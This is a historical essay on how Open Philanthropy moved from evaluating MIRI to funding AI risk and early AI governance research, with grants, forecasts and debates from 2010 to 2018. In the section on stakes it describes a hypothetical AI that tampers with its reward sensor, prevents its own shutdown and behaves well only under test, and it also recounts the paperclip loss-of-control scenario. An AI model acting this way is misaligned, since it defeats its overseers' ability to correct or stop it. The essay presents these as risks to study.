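# How Open Philanthropy Came to Fund AI Governance

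## Why a charity evaluator began to study AI risk, up to 2015

Open Philanthropy is a US grantmaker whose causes include malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and risks from artificial intelligence. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends a few charities to donors. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organisation in June 2017. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and Asana. Open Philanthropy was first called GiveWell Labs and then the Open Philanthropy Project, and many of its early documents carry GiveWell's name. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, by which time it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion.

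The organisation chooses causes before it chooses grants. Coefficient Giving (2025) lists three criteria for comparing causes. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the cause already attracts, which matters because a dollar tends to go further where few others are spending. Tractability is how much a philanthropic funder can contribute to progress. A cause that does well enough on these criteria can become a focus area, to which the organisation commits staff and money for several years.

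Work on AI risk can be broadly divided into technical safety research and AI governance. Technical safety research tries to make AI systems behave as intended, for example by developing methods that let a system explain its decisions to its users. AI governance concerns the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that shape how AI's development and use affect society. It includes questions such as whether governments should ban certain autonomous weapons. Open Philanthropy had no program in either area at first, and its interest in AI risk began when donors asked about one small charity.

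### From one charity to a cause

The charity was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the possible danger from machines far more intelligent than people. Some of GiveWell's followers kept asking what GiveWell thought of the Institute. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, answered briefly in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that he saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI but did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor.

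The discussion under that post was mainly about how to treat tiny probabilities. One argument was that even a minute chance of helping justifies a donation if human survival is at stake. Nick Beckstead, who later worked on catastrophic risks for GiveWell, pointed out that a vote in some swing states has about a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and that voting can still be reasonable. Karnofsky replied that low probabilities alone did not put him off, and that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number. He objected to investing when he had no real sense of the probability and only the hypothetical stakes were large, a situation he called "Pascal's mugging".

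In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed the Institute's staff. The Institute was spending around $500,000 a year and had no immediate plans for using more money. He told them he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an AI with the wrong goals could threaten human existence, but was "a pretty long way from sold" on their team and approach (Karnofsky, 2011). He wanted outside evidence of their ability, such as patents, publications or commercial products. The staff replied that publishing insights useful for building general AI might itself be dangerous. Like him, they rejected Pascal's mugging as a reason to donate. Later that year he put similar questions to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the Institute.

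The long version of his doubts came in a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong. The Institute hoped to develop a theory for giving a superintelligent AI a "Friendly" utility function, meaning a goal reasonably in harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky (2012) made three objections:

- Even if experts had checked the theory and believed it airtight, he put the chance of a catastrophic result from switching such a machine on at over 90%. Complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this one allowed no experiment beforehand.
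- The Institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays the result and leaves the decision to a person, as Google Maps does with a route. He thought advanced AI would probably be able to run as a tool, and that this would be much safer.
- The Institute's scenario required many specific things to happen. Narrower AI systems might change the world so much beforehand that any theory written in 2012 would be useless.

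He also doubted the organisation, citing weak arguments, few impressive endorsements and a 2009 theft of $118,803 from a budget of $541,080. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded that the complaints were generally either correct or not yet clearly answered in writing.

Two parts of the post matter more for what came later than the dispute over MIRI. The first is a brief reply to people who had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He answered that developers that reckless were unlikely to apply a theory of friendliness, so the right response was security measures to keep people from launching unsafe systems. This is a governance argument, although he did not call it one. Second, he judged the cause separately from the charity. He called the reduction of existential risk "a fairly promising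 area for philanthropy" and put it on the working agenda of GiveWell Labs. He later revised much of his view of MIRI, but the decision to study the cause did not have to wait for that.

### The cause on a shortlist

By 2014 the staff were comparing global catastrophic risks, meaning those severe enough to change humanity's long-term course for the worse. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) applied the three criteria to the whole category. Importance was high, especially for anyone who gives weight to future generations. Few philanthropists were interested in risks other than climate change and nuclear security. Tractability looked poor because humanity has little experience with such events and a funder would struggle to know whether its money had helped.

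Berger, a senior research analyst at GiveWell, was more worried about threats from technology than from nature. If humans had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, their odds of lasting 300,000 years would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the natural risk is probably low. New technologies have no such track record. He ranked biosecurity first, geoengineering second and AI third, with little confidence in the third place. Most AI researchers seemed unworried about powerful autonomous agents, and he was inclined to defer to them, though he had seen no rigorous public assessment supporting their view and thought one might be worth funding. Karnofsky added in a note that he found the cause substantially more promising. He suspected that little was being done because people had neglected the problem, not because they had good reason to be confident.

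Berger had already asked computer scientists about AI risk, and their answers differed widely. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, said advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years and ranked computer viruses and privacy above it. Nine days later, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a leading AI textbook, said the risks needed attention now. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), Dietterich, of Oregon State University, said he was more worried about AI-enabled crime than runaway self-improvement. He saw no evidence that runaway self-improvement was likely, and mentioned a military-funded assistant that filled its disk drives after about a week of learning.

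Policy came up in these talks without much prompting. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell compared AI to nuclear weapons because a race to improve and deploy the technology follows once it exists, and regulation may not keep up. No single international body set standards for AI. He also thought advanced AI would be easier to police than engineered pathogens, since building it would take significant infrastructure and expertise. Dietterich wanted public discussion of how to regulate self-driving cars and certify medical systems that keep learning. He said he would welcome a foundation that brought computer scientists together with lawyers, philosophers and economists. Even the two sceptics thought the long-term questions deserved more study than they were getting, though three interviews cannot represent the whole field.

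### The January 2015 conference

That autumn, Karnofsky (2014) reported in *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* that Howie Lempel, who led the work on catastrophic risks, was studying biosecurity and geoengineering in some depth and AI in less depth. The staff then paused the AI investigation. They had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists engaged so little with arguments like those in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and they had learned that the Future of Life Institute, a new Boston nonprofit, was planning a conference on that subject. Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised the project, attended the conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

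In its March 2015 progress post, Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". The staff took an open letter that followed the meeting as fairly clear evidence that a wide range of experts saw real risks and thought useful research on them could begin. Elon Musk then pledged $10 million for such research. Both the letter and the pledge were relevant to Berger's main reason for caution, which was that experts seemed indifferent.

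It is less clear how much the signatures proved. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the fuller report that followed in August, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis among the signatories, along with Dietterich and Mitchell, who had played down the more dramatic risks less than a year before. The letter was broad enough for people with very different worries to sign. GiveWell acknowledged this but argued that the letter supported action either way. Either the signatories worried about losing control of AI, which was a reason to take the problem more seriously, or they had signed without thinking about it, which meant that the people best placed to examine the risk were failing to do so. Signing without thinking would be evidence of neglect, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

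Biosecurity still came first in the March ranking. The staff thought it the most threatening risk on their list "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence", but they decided the order by where they could put a person to work. Governments already spent heavily on biosecurity and foundations spent little, so a specialist had a chance to influence a lot of public money, and the field was complicated enough to need one. Lempel's team was fairly convinced that real opportunities existed. AI was in the next tier, alongside geoengineering and geomagnetic storms, because the field was small and offered few places to send a grant.

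Musk's $10 million pledge was five times the combined annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which were about $1 million each. It made Open Philanthropy's decision harder because it showed that the cause had become respectable but might also use up the good funding opportunities. Open Philanthropy decided to stay in close contact with the Future of Life Institute and see what gaps remained.

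### The August 2015 report

The August report was a "shallow investigation", a brief study that staff used to decide what to look into further. Its longest argument concerned loss of control. Following Bostrom, the staff described an AI that manages a factory with the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and ends up converting the Earth into paperclips. Such a system would be very capably pursuing the flawed goal its makers had given it, rather than misunderstanding them. GiveWell called the argument highly speculative but gave several reasons for it. Humans dominate other species apparently because of a modest edge in intelligence. Fast-learning systems might change too quickly for trial and error to keep them safe. And machine learning had made much more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring appropriate goals.

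The staff also wrote that losing control of an AI seemed to require a system with very broad abilities that acts as an agent, and that narrower tools might transform the world first, a point Karnofsky had made in 2012. Progress might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from the level of strong human players to beating everyone. The staff cited a survey in which many researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within ten years, though they had not vetted the figure. They concluded that a plausible risk with very large stakes justified preparation even under extreme uncertainty.

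A shorter passage covered how people might use AI against each other. Governments could use machine learning to sift surveillance data, attackers could use it to break into internet-connected devices, and a very capable system might run a country's military strategy. GiveWell wrote that nuclear deterrence could become unstable if one state expected another to gain an advantage from such a system, even before the system existed. The staff judged these risks "potentially as important as the risks related to loss of control", and noted that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not made them a major focus.

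That judgement rested largely on one adviser. Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at Baidu's Silicon Valley AI lab, had suggested that the geopolitical danger might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI, and among the hardest to address. The footnotes cite conversation with him as the basis for the comparison, and he approved the wording. This is thin evidence compared with the book-length case for loss of control. The judgement still had a large practical implication, because a perfectly obedient AI system is no safer in the hands of a government that wants to use it for repression or war, and technical safety research does little about that problem.

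The report listed five organisations already working on AI risk. It gave financial figures of about $1 million a year for the Future of Humanity Institute and $1,237,557 in 2014 revenue for MIRI. The Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence were too new to have such figures.

Ideas about what to fund were much further along for technical research than for policy. Amodei and Steinhardt proposed specific research areas, including systems that learn human values and systems that detect when they are likely to be wrong. For policy, the staff mostly had questions. Many came from the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, such as whether rules should be national or global, whether they should be mandatory or voluntary, and whether anyone could verify compliance. The staff also asked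 what policy research or advocacy could do about weaponisation and misuse, whether methods from nuclear weapons policy would carry over, and how the risk of misuse compared in size with the risk of loss of control. They considered it premature to advocate regulation.

### The first grant

The same month, Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant, $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute. The money added to Musk's funding for the institute's grant competition. Future of Life Institute (2015) had offered about $6 million in a first round, split between project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for small teams and larger grants for research centres. In March, the institute's *AI grant results* (2015) reported that about 300 applicants had requested around $100 million in total. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. Outside experts reviewed those confidentially,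 and a panel made the final choices in late June.

Open Philanthropy had no formal say over the winners, but it was more involved in the process than an ordinary donor. Lempel and Amodei read the first-round applications, and representatives attended the panel meeting. In a later progress report, Open Philanthropy said Amodei had argued for advancing 11 proposals. Ten advanced, probably because of his support, and four of those won grants.

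The competition also answered the question Musk's pledge had raised in March. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), there were more strong proposals than $6 million could cover. Musk's money also had to be paid out in equal parts over three years, so it would be nearly impossible to spend in full if any winning project was shorter than that. With the extra $1,186,000, the panel could fund every proposal it ranked among the strongest.

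GiveWell openly acknowledged several problems. The Future of Life Institute was both a partner and a fundraiser, and the first round contained significantly fewer very strong proposals than its estimates had implied. Organisers had told finalists that proposals with small budgets stood a better chance, which may have driven away some leading institutions and left deep learning under-represented. GiveWell staff also had personal ties to several applicants. Beckstead, who took part in the decision, was a friend and former coworker of Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition.

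Most of the 37 winning projects that GiveWell singled out were technical, but some dealt with policy. Michael Webb of Stanford would study how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial, and Heather Roff how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control". The only grant for a centre went to Bostrom, for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. A news story on the Oxford Martin School's page *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* put the centre's funding at $1.5 million, more than Open Philanthropy's whole contribution. Bostrom said there that the centre would study the strategic implications of AI that exceeds human abilities, and which policy responses could best reduce the risks.

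## Karnofsky's 2016 argument and the place of policy in it

In May 2016, before Open Philanthropy split from GiveWell, Karnofsky explained in two blog posts why it was making risks from advanced AI a major priority. The first defined the kind of AI he had in mind and estimated how soon it might arrive. The second presented his argument, which has four premises: there is at least a 10% chance that transformative AI will arrive within 20 years; the stakes are high enough to justify acting on a chance that small; few funders or institutions are working on the risks; and people can do useful work on them now. Karnofsky held the last premise more firmly for technical research than for policy.

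### What counts as transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. An AI technology is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

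- It could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology that people come to regard as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, without help and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

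An AI system could be transformative under Karnofsky's definition even if it could not drive a car or look after a child. It would qualify if it read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments so well that technology advanced as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution. Driverless cars on every road would not qualify. They would put many people out of work, but driving accounts for nowhere near half of the world's jobs or wages, and Karnofsky listed autonomous vehicles among the developments that could be very important without being transformative. He left some cases open, such as a big leap in surveillance, which might or might not qualify depending on how it played out.

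"Transformative AI" is a broader term than "superintelligence", which Bostrom defines as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains. Karnofsky wanted a broad term because AI might change the world in many ways, most of which do not require copying everything a human brain does. AI that meets a broad definition is also more likely to arrive early. But Karnofsky thought a globally catastrophic accident made sense only for some kinds of transformative AI, so a 10% chance of transformative AI does not mean a 10% chance of a system that people could lose control of.

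### At least 10% by 2036

Karnofsky said he was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%.

In the survey that GiveWell had cited in 2015, leading AI researchers' median date for a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs was 2024, and the mean was 2034. This gave Karnofsky some support, but he put little weight on it because he thought the researchers were answering off the cuff. Recent progress impressed him more. In a standard image-recognition contest, the best error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. Much of the gain came from deep learning, a general method for fitting very complex models to data. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough for transformative AI.

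He relied most on long discussions with three technical advisers: Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah. With three other early-career researchers, they were compiling a list of the core problems AI had not yet solved. None clearly required decades of trial and error, and the group's combined views suggested a chance of at least 10%.

Karnofsky acknowledged the obvious objection that this evidence was private and came from friends. He described the three advisers as close friends, relatively junior and unrepresentative of the field, and he did not expect to convince outsiders with a list they could not read. He also named the "echo chamber" as one of his main reservations about the cause. He replied that nobody else he could reach had thought about the question in such detail. In its essay on how it takes risks, Open Philanthropy added that a rule against taking advice from friends would exclude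 some of the best-informed people, and that staff tried to compensate by disclosing relationships and looking for the best counterarguments. This is a decent reason to listen to friends, but it does not make their estimates independent. Six people who have worked on the same list for months provide much less evidence than six separate forecasts.

Another objection is that such forecasts are futile, and Karnofsky conceded that this might be true. AI researchers had been badly overoptimistic before the mid-1970s, though he thought they had been fairly cautious since. He also had to explain why he was not falling for the "Pascal's mugging" he had warned about for years. He answered that his investigation could have turned out differently, since a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems would have lowered his estimate. He also put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete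 with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less. So the 10% was more than a refusal to rule something out, though it is harder to know whether he could tell 10% from 3% on a question like this.

Open Philanthropy later tried a method that used almost no details of AI research. One calculation treats each year since 1956, when the field began, as an attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. It assumes a 1-in-300 chance of success in the first year and lowers the chance a little after each failure. By 2020, after 64 failures, the chance is 1 in 364 per year, which adds up to about 4% by 2036. The analyst favoured starting chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which give about 1.5% to 9% by 2036. These figures were one step in a longer analysis, and AGI is a stricter standard than transformative AI. They still suggest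 that Karnofsky's 10% was a little high for someone who knew only how long people had been trying, and that most of the case for it had to come from recent progress.

Recent progress has supported Karnofsky's forecast. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, by then the organisation's chief executive and president, wrote that the forecast "felt very bold at the time" but now seemed accurate or even conservative. They noted that the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was June 2033. Berger and Oehlsen had an interest in praising their organisation's foresight, but Berger had worked mostly on global health and had been sceptical of his colleagues' AI work. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he wrote that people who expected AGI soon had predicted the last year much better than he had, and that AI systems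 were starting to do significant chunks of engineering work.

The forecast still has ten years to run, and people may disagree about whether it has come true. The condition about jobs depends on what AI can do, and employers may take years to use it. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives only a 25% chance that it will take less than three years to get from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. Open Philanthropy had explained that it did not expect the full impact by the deadline, only that developments might by then have made that impact more or less inevitable. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence against the forecast.

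### The stakes

In the second post, Karnofsky divided the gravest dangers into misuse and accidents. Transformative AI could speed up the development of some enormously powerful technology, which authoritarian governments or terrorists could misuse to do damage that might be permanent. Accidents would come from AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Karnofsky's example was a system that learns by maximising a reward, as DeepMind's Atari player did with the game score. If such a system were much more capable and had access to the outside world, it could get the most reward by tampering with the sensor that measures the reward and preventing anyone from switching the system off. It might behave well in every test because no test gave it the opportunity to do this.

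He gave lower priority to unemployment and inequality because those harms would probably arrive gradually and be less extreme, and because other people were already paying more attention to them.

Karnofsky compared AI with other causes by their expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is worth as much as one that is certain to prevent 500. Open Philanthropy calls its version of this approach "hits-based giving". It accepts that most grants may achieve little in return for a chance that a few achieve a great deal, and it was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail. The largest US policy reforms it had considered might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought the stakes of transformative AI were so much higher that they more than made up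 for there being only a 10% chance of it mattering within 20 years.

The 10% is only the first number in the calculation. For a grant to prevent a catastrophe, transformative AI has to arrive, it has to be dangerous, everyone else's precautions have to be insufficient, and the grant has to make the difference. If each step had a 10% chance, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000. A grant could still be worth making at those odds when the stakes are global, but the case for it would be very different from one based on a 10% chance. Karnofsky put no figures on the later steps. His impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because he expected people to take measures against it, and he acknowledged that prevention might turn out to be easy and early work a waste. He replied that a philanthropist in his position should be willing to take major risks. That is a defense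 of long shots in general, and it does little to help distinguish good ones from bad ones.

In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (December 2016), Wildeford proposed a study of how often hits-based grants succeed and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. AI grants would have been hard to include because Open Philanthropy expected to wait a very long time for results. Coefficient Giving now describes its expectations more mildly, saying that some grants will have no impact, many will do about as well as expected, and a few will account for a disproportionate share of the good.

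### Few people at work, and why

Karnofsky found that AI research was a large and growing field, but very little of it was about reducing catastrophic risks. Most of the groups focused on those risks had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning. Musk was now putting his time and significant funding into OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

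Karnofsky acknowledged that several rich AI labs had said they wanted to reduce the risks and might end up doing everything Open Philanthropy planned to support. He replied that there were far more open technical questions than people working on them, and that academic careers gave researchers little reason to take them up. His reply is stronger for policy, though he did not say so, because a company has good reasons to make its products reliable but less reason to pay for research on how governments should restrain it.

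The shortage of experts might also have meant that experts saw nothing worth doing, as Karnofsky had once believed. In his September 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled assuming in 2012 that specialists had strong arguments against MIRI's views but hadn't bothered to publish them. His best guess was that they had in mind something like his own distinction between tools and agents.

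He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know people in machine learning, whose colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks but did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing them. The reception of *Superintelligence* surprised him even more. He had expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it, since its message was so close to MIRI's, but it drew a lot of favourable attention, and he saw no researcher use the tool argument against it. He had also lost some confidence in that argument for technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and people found it very hard to see how deep learning systems reached their conclusions. After the Puerto Rico conference, he decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

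In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) connected this to two broader changes in his views. He had come to respect the effective altruism community's judgement, because its members had noticed AI risk early and several of their other favourite causes had also done well in his own investigations. He also no longer thought a project needed quick feedback to succeed. He had found many people in the history of philanthropy who achieved a great deal mostly by reasoning about a problem.

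Karnofsky's account is convincing about the hidden counterarguments, because he looked for them where they should have been and found none. But the lack of a good objection from experts does not show that an idea is true. His new outlook also gave less weight to the silence of established experts and more to the interests of effective altruists, so he would find it harder to catch a mistake that was common among effective altruists. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had strong connections in that community, and he considered his changing social circle a real but relatively minor influence.

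In early 2016, Open Philanthropy staff sought outside opinions by asking 35 AI researchers they did not already know well for a conversation. They had spoken to 25 by the time of the second post, about three-quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. The staff made a particular effort to find sceptics but met fewer than they had expected. Most of the researchers had spent little time on the subject and seemed generally supportive of the plans.

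These conversations are good evidence that AI researchers would not treat the project as absurd, which mattered to a funder that needed their help, but poor evidence about the size of the risk. A few prominent people who were probably very sceptical declined to talk. Those who did talk had limited time, had mostly not studied the question, and were speaking to a possible funder of their field. Karnofsky said the conversations had made him slightly more positive, which seems about right.

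### Technical work and the bet on staff time

Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. Transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and by then researchers might be using methods so different that no work from 2016 would apply. In 2015, GiveWell had raised the related worry that other people might do the most important work once the risks were closer and easier to understand, which would make early efforts redundant.

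The forecast changed Karnofsky's mind here too. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, there would be less time for methods to change and for others to catch up, and grants mattered most in that scenario. The reply is sound, but it makes the fourth premise depend partly on the first. He also had a reason that did not depend on the first premise, which was that a funder could help a field grow so that it would exist when the danger became clearer, even if its early research proved useless.

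For technical research, he could also point to specific problems, such as how to build systems that learn what people value, that do not take control of their own rewards, or that detect when their surroundings have changed too much for their training to be reliable. Academics and companies already had methods to start from.

Even so, Karnofsky could make few grants quickly, so he described the decision as a bet of senior staff time more than of money. Open Philanthropy had more money than its staff could spend well. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky wrote that he and Beckstead would each give AI significant time, and that Dewey, who had joined the staff, would work on it full time. Karnofsky expected this to displace other important work, such as choosing new causes. He set a target of at least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and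 farm animal welfare, but no target for AI.

The results for the year fit that description. Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, reported the following approximate totals:

| Cause | Grants recommended in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity | $21 million |
| Criminal justice reform | $20 million |
| Farm animal welfare | $15 million |
| Risks from advanced AI | $11 million |

The AI grants went mainly to academic research on technical safety and to existing organisations. Karnofsky could not yet point to any tangible impact, though he felt much better informed. He said that no other top-priority work had suffered. That may be slightly generous, because he had set no 2016 goal for scientific research, partly to free senior staff for AI, and at the end of the year Open Philanthropy still had no focus areas in science.

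### The "preliminary" case for policy

Karnofsky was less sure about policy than about technical research. In the second post he wrote that he thought there were important technical challenges to work on, but that he "preliminarily" felt there was useful policy work. He wanted institutions with strong policy expertise to consider different ways transformative AI might arrive, and to work out how governments, companies and researchers should respond to each. They would also ask machine learning researchers which early signs to look for. They could start with near-term problems such as surveillance and drones. For policy he was describing the kind of institution he hoped to fund, while for technical research he could already name the problems. His staff were still having initial conversations about which kinds of misuse to worry about.

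The imbalance is awkward because the staff had judged in 2015 that misuse might be as important as loss of control. Karnofsky suggested that technical research could help with misuse indirectly, because people could turn their attention to misuse if accidents proved easy to prevent. But they would then be starting late on misuse, which technical research does the least to solve.

Karnofsky worried specifically that policy work might provoke bad regulation. GiveWell had considered this risk in its 2015 report and guessed that work in the field would reduce it overall, for three reasons. Careful thought about policy would make unnecessary rules less likely. Governments might eventually regulate AI whatever funders did, and would do it better if someone had studied the options. And if computer scientists visibly took the risks of AI seriously, the public might see less need for regulation. The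 third reason supports technical research but not policy grants.

By May 2016 Karnofsky was more worried. He thought regulating AI at that point would probably be unhelpful or harmful, because it could slow down useful systems that posed little risk or drive research underground or abroad. Exaggerated media stories had already made such regulation more likely, and he believed that efforts to publicise the risks had contributed to those stories. AI researchers who opposed regulation might also become hostile to any discussion of risk. He now also saw a problem with the grantees, because people whose job is to study misuse have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible.

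He replied that premature regulation was already a danger, whether or not Open Philanthropy funded anyone. He was therefore interested in supporting institutions that could provide "thoughtful, credible, public analysis" of whether and when governments should intervene, even if they only argued against intervention for the foreseeable future.

This answers the general worry fairly well, because if politicians are going to discuss AI anyway, good analysis is likely to improve the discussion. It does not answer the worry about incentives. Karnofsky described what a careful institution would do, but an institution funded to study misuse gains from public alarm, however careful its founders are. The existing danger of bad regulation does not remove that incentive, and a grantee could make the danger worse. Karnofsky also did not discuss the opposite incentive. A grantee that knows its funder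 considers regulation premature may be reluctant to conclude that it no longer is.

Open Philanthropy could have reduced both problems by making long-term grants with few conditions, which would give research groups less need to chase headlines or please their funder. Karnofsky argued elsewhere in the post for steady support that did not depend on immediate plans for impact, but he did not connect this to the incentives of policy researchers. His remaining safeguard was to choose people whose judgement he trusted, and most of the people he knew who had thought about AI strategy worked at a handful of small organisations close to effective altruism.

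## The first grants: the Future of Humanity Institute and early policy research

One of those organisations was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Bostrom was director. Open Philanthropy gave it about $2 million in general support in 2016, mainly for reserves and new staff rather than a particular policy project, but some of the money helped pay for one of the first research programs on AI governance. Several smaller grants were explicitly for policy or governance. Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million to OpenAI, hoping to influence how a leading AI lab handled safety and governance. Estimates of how much it spent on governance in these years therefore depend on whether grants are classified by their stated purpose, by what the grantee did with the money, or by what Open Philanthropy hoped to achieve.

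### General support for an institute in Oxford

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained the Oxford grant in March 2017, although Karnofsky had already counted it in the total for 2016. The grant was £1,620,452 ($1,995,425). The institute planned to add £1 million to its unrestricted reserves of about £327,000 and spend the rest on new junior staff. Since its expenses were around £1 million a year, the grant raised its reserves from about four months' spending to about sixteen. Most of its income came from academic grants, which are large and hard to predict. The larger reserves let it offer someone a job without waiting for the result of a grant application, or keep a researcher on between grants.

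The case for the money was partly about pandemics, because the decision also covered an earlier grant of £88,922 ($115,652), which the institute used to hire Piers Millett, a former UN official, to work on biosecurity. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017), the two grants were conceptually one, and the larger part came later for logistical reasons.

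Beckstead, who investigated the grant, made Bostrom central to his case for it. He thought *Superintelligence* was the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date, and he saw the chance of more work from Bostrom as a key benefit. He also valued the breadth of the institute's researchers, their sympathy with effective altruism and their technical collaboration with DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about AI.

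The reservations partly weakened this case. Bostrom already had funding for his own work, and more than a third of the grant was for junior researchers, to whom he gave relatively little guidance. Extra money might therefore achieve much less than the institute's past record suggested. The institute's technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology was somewhat limited, which could reduce its credibility or lead it to miss important points. It also had relatively little experience of policy analysis and advocacy.

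Karnofsky had said he wanted to fund institutions with strong policy expertise, but the Future of Humanity Institute had done little policy work, though its staff had thought about advanced AI for years. The grant makes sense as preparation for governance research if policy skills were easier to add than an interest in transformative AI, and the institute was already trying to add them. Its *Annual Review 2016* described AI strategy as an area where the institute had a comparative advantage and said it would focus on this more in 2017. The institute had hired Miles Brundage as a policy research fellow. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of its researchers, had given evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, which cited the institute when it recommended a standing commission on AI. This is some sign of influence, though giving evidence is a small part of what a policy institute does.

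### Allan Dafoe and the Governance of AI Program

The institute was also recruiting an international relations specialist from "a top US university". The description fits Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist who studied peace between great powers. In 2016 he and Carrick Flynn, a project manager at the institute, had set up a Global Politics of AI Research Group with eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers.

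Open Philanthropy helped to pay for Dafoe's move. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* lists two gifts to Yale in July 2017, totaling $299,320. They covered two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences, and Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance while he did part of the research in Oxford. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave £323,646 ($429,770) directly to Oxford for the same research. All three were governance grants, since their whole subject was the politics of advanced AI. Together they came to about $729,000, a little over a third of the general support given in 2017.

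At the end of 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute announced a Governance of AI Program under Bostrom and Dafoe. GovAI, as the program is now called, says it began at Yale in 2016, while Creighton (2018), in *Governing AI*, traces it to the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre that had won money in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. Both accounts can be true, because Dafoe brought his research group to an institute that already had a centre for such work. Open Philanthropy's first AI grant helped fund the 2015 competition, so there is a weak case that the grant supported governance.

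Dafoe divided the program's subject into three groups of questions:

- How is AI likely to develop, and how would each path change the problem of governing it?
- How will governments, companies and other groups pursue their own interests in AI, and what dangers could result?
- What would a good system for governing advanced AI look like, and what values should it serve?

Dafoe turned these into a long research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), which he first drafted in the month of the Yale gifts. Jade Leung, one of the program's researchers, told Creighton in August 2018 that it did not yet have policy recommendations robust enough for governments to act on. In 2016 Karnofsky had hoped for careful public analysis before any push for regulation, and the program's work was close to that. Because it was still at this stage, nobody could yet judge the program by its effect on policy.

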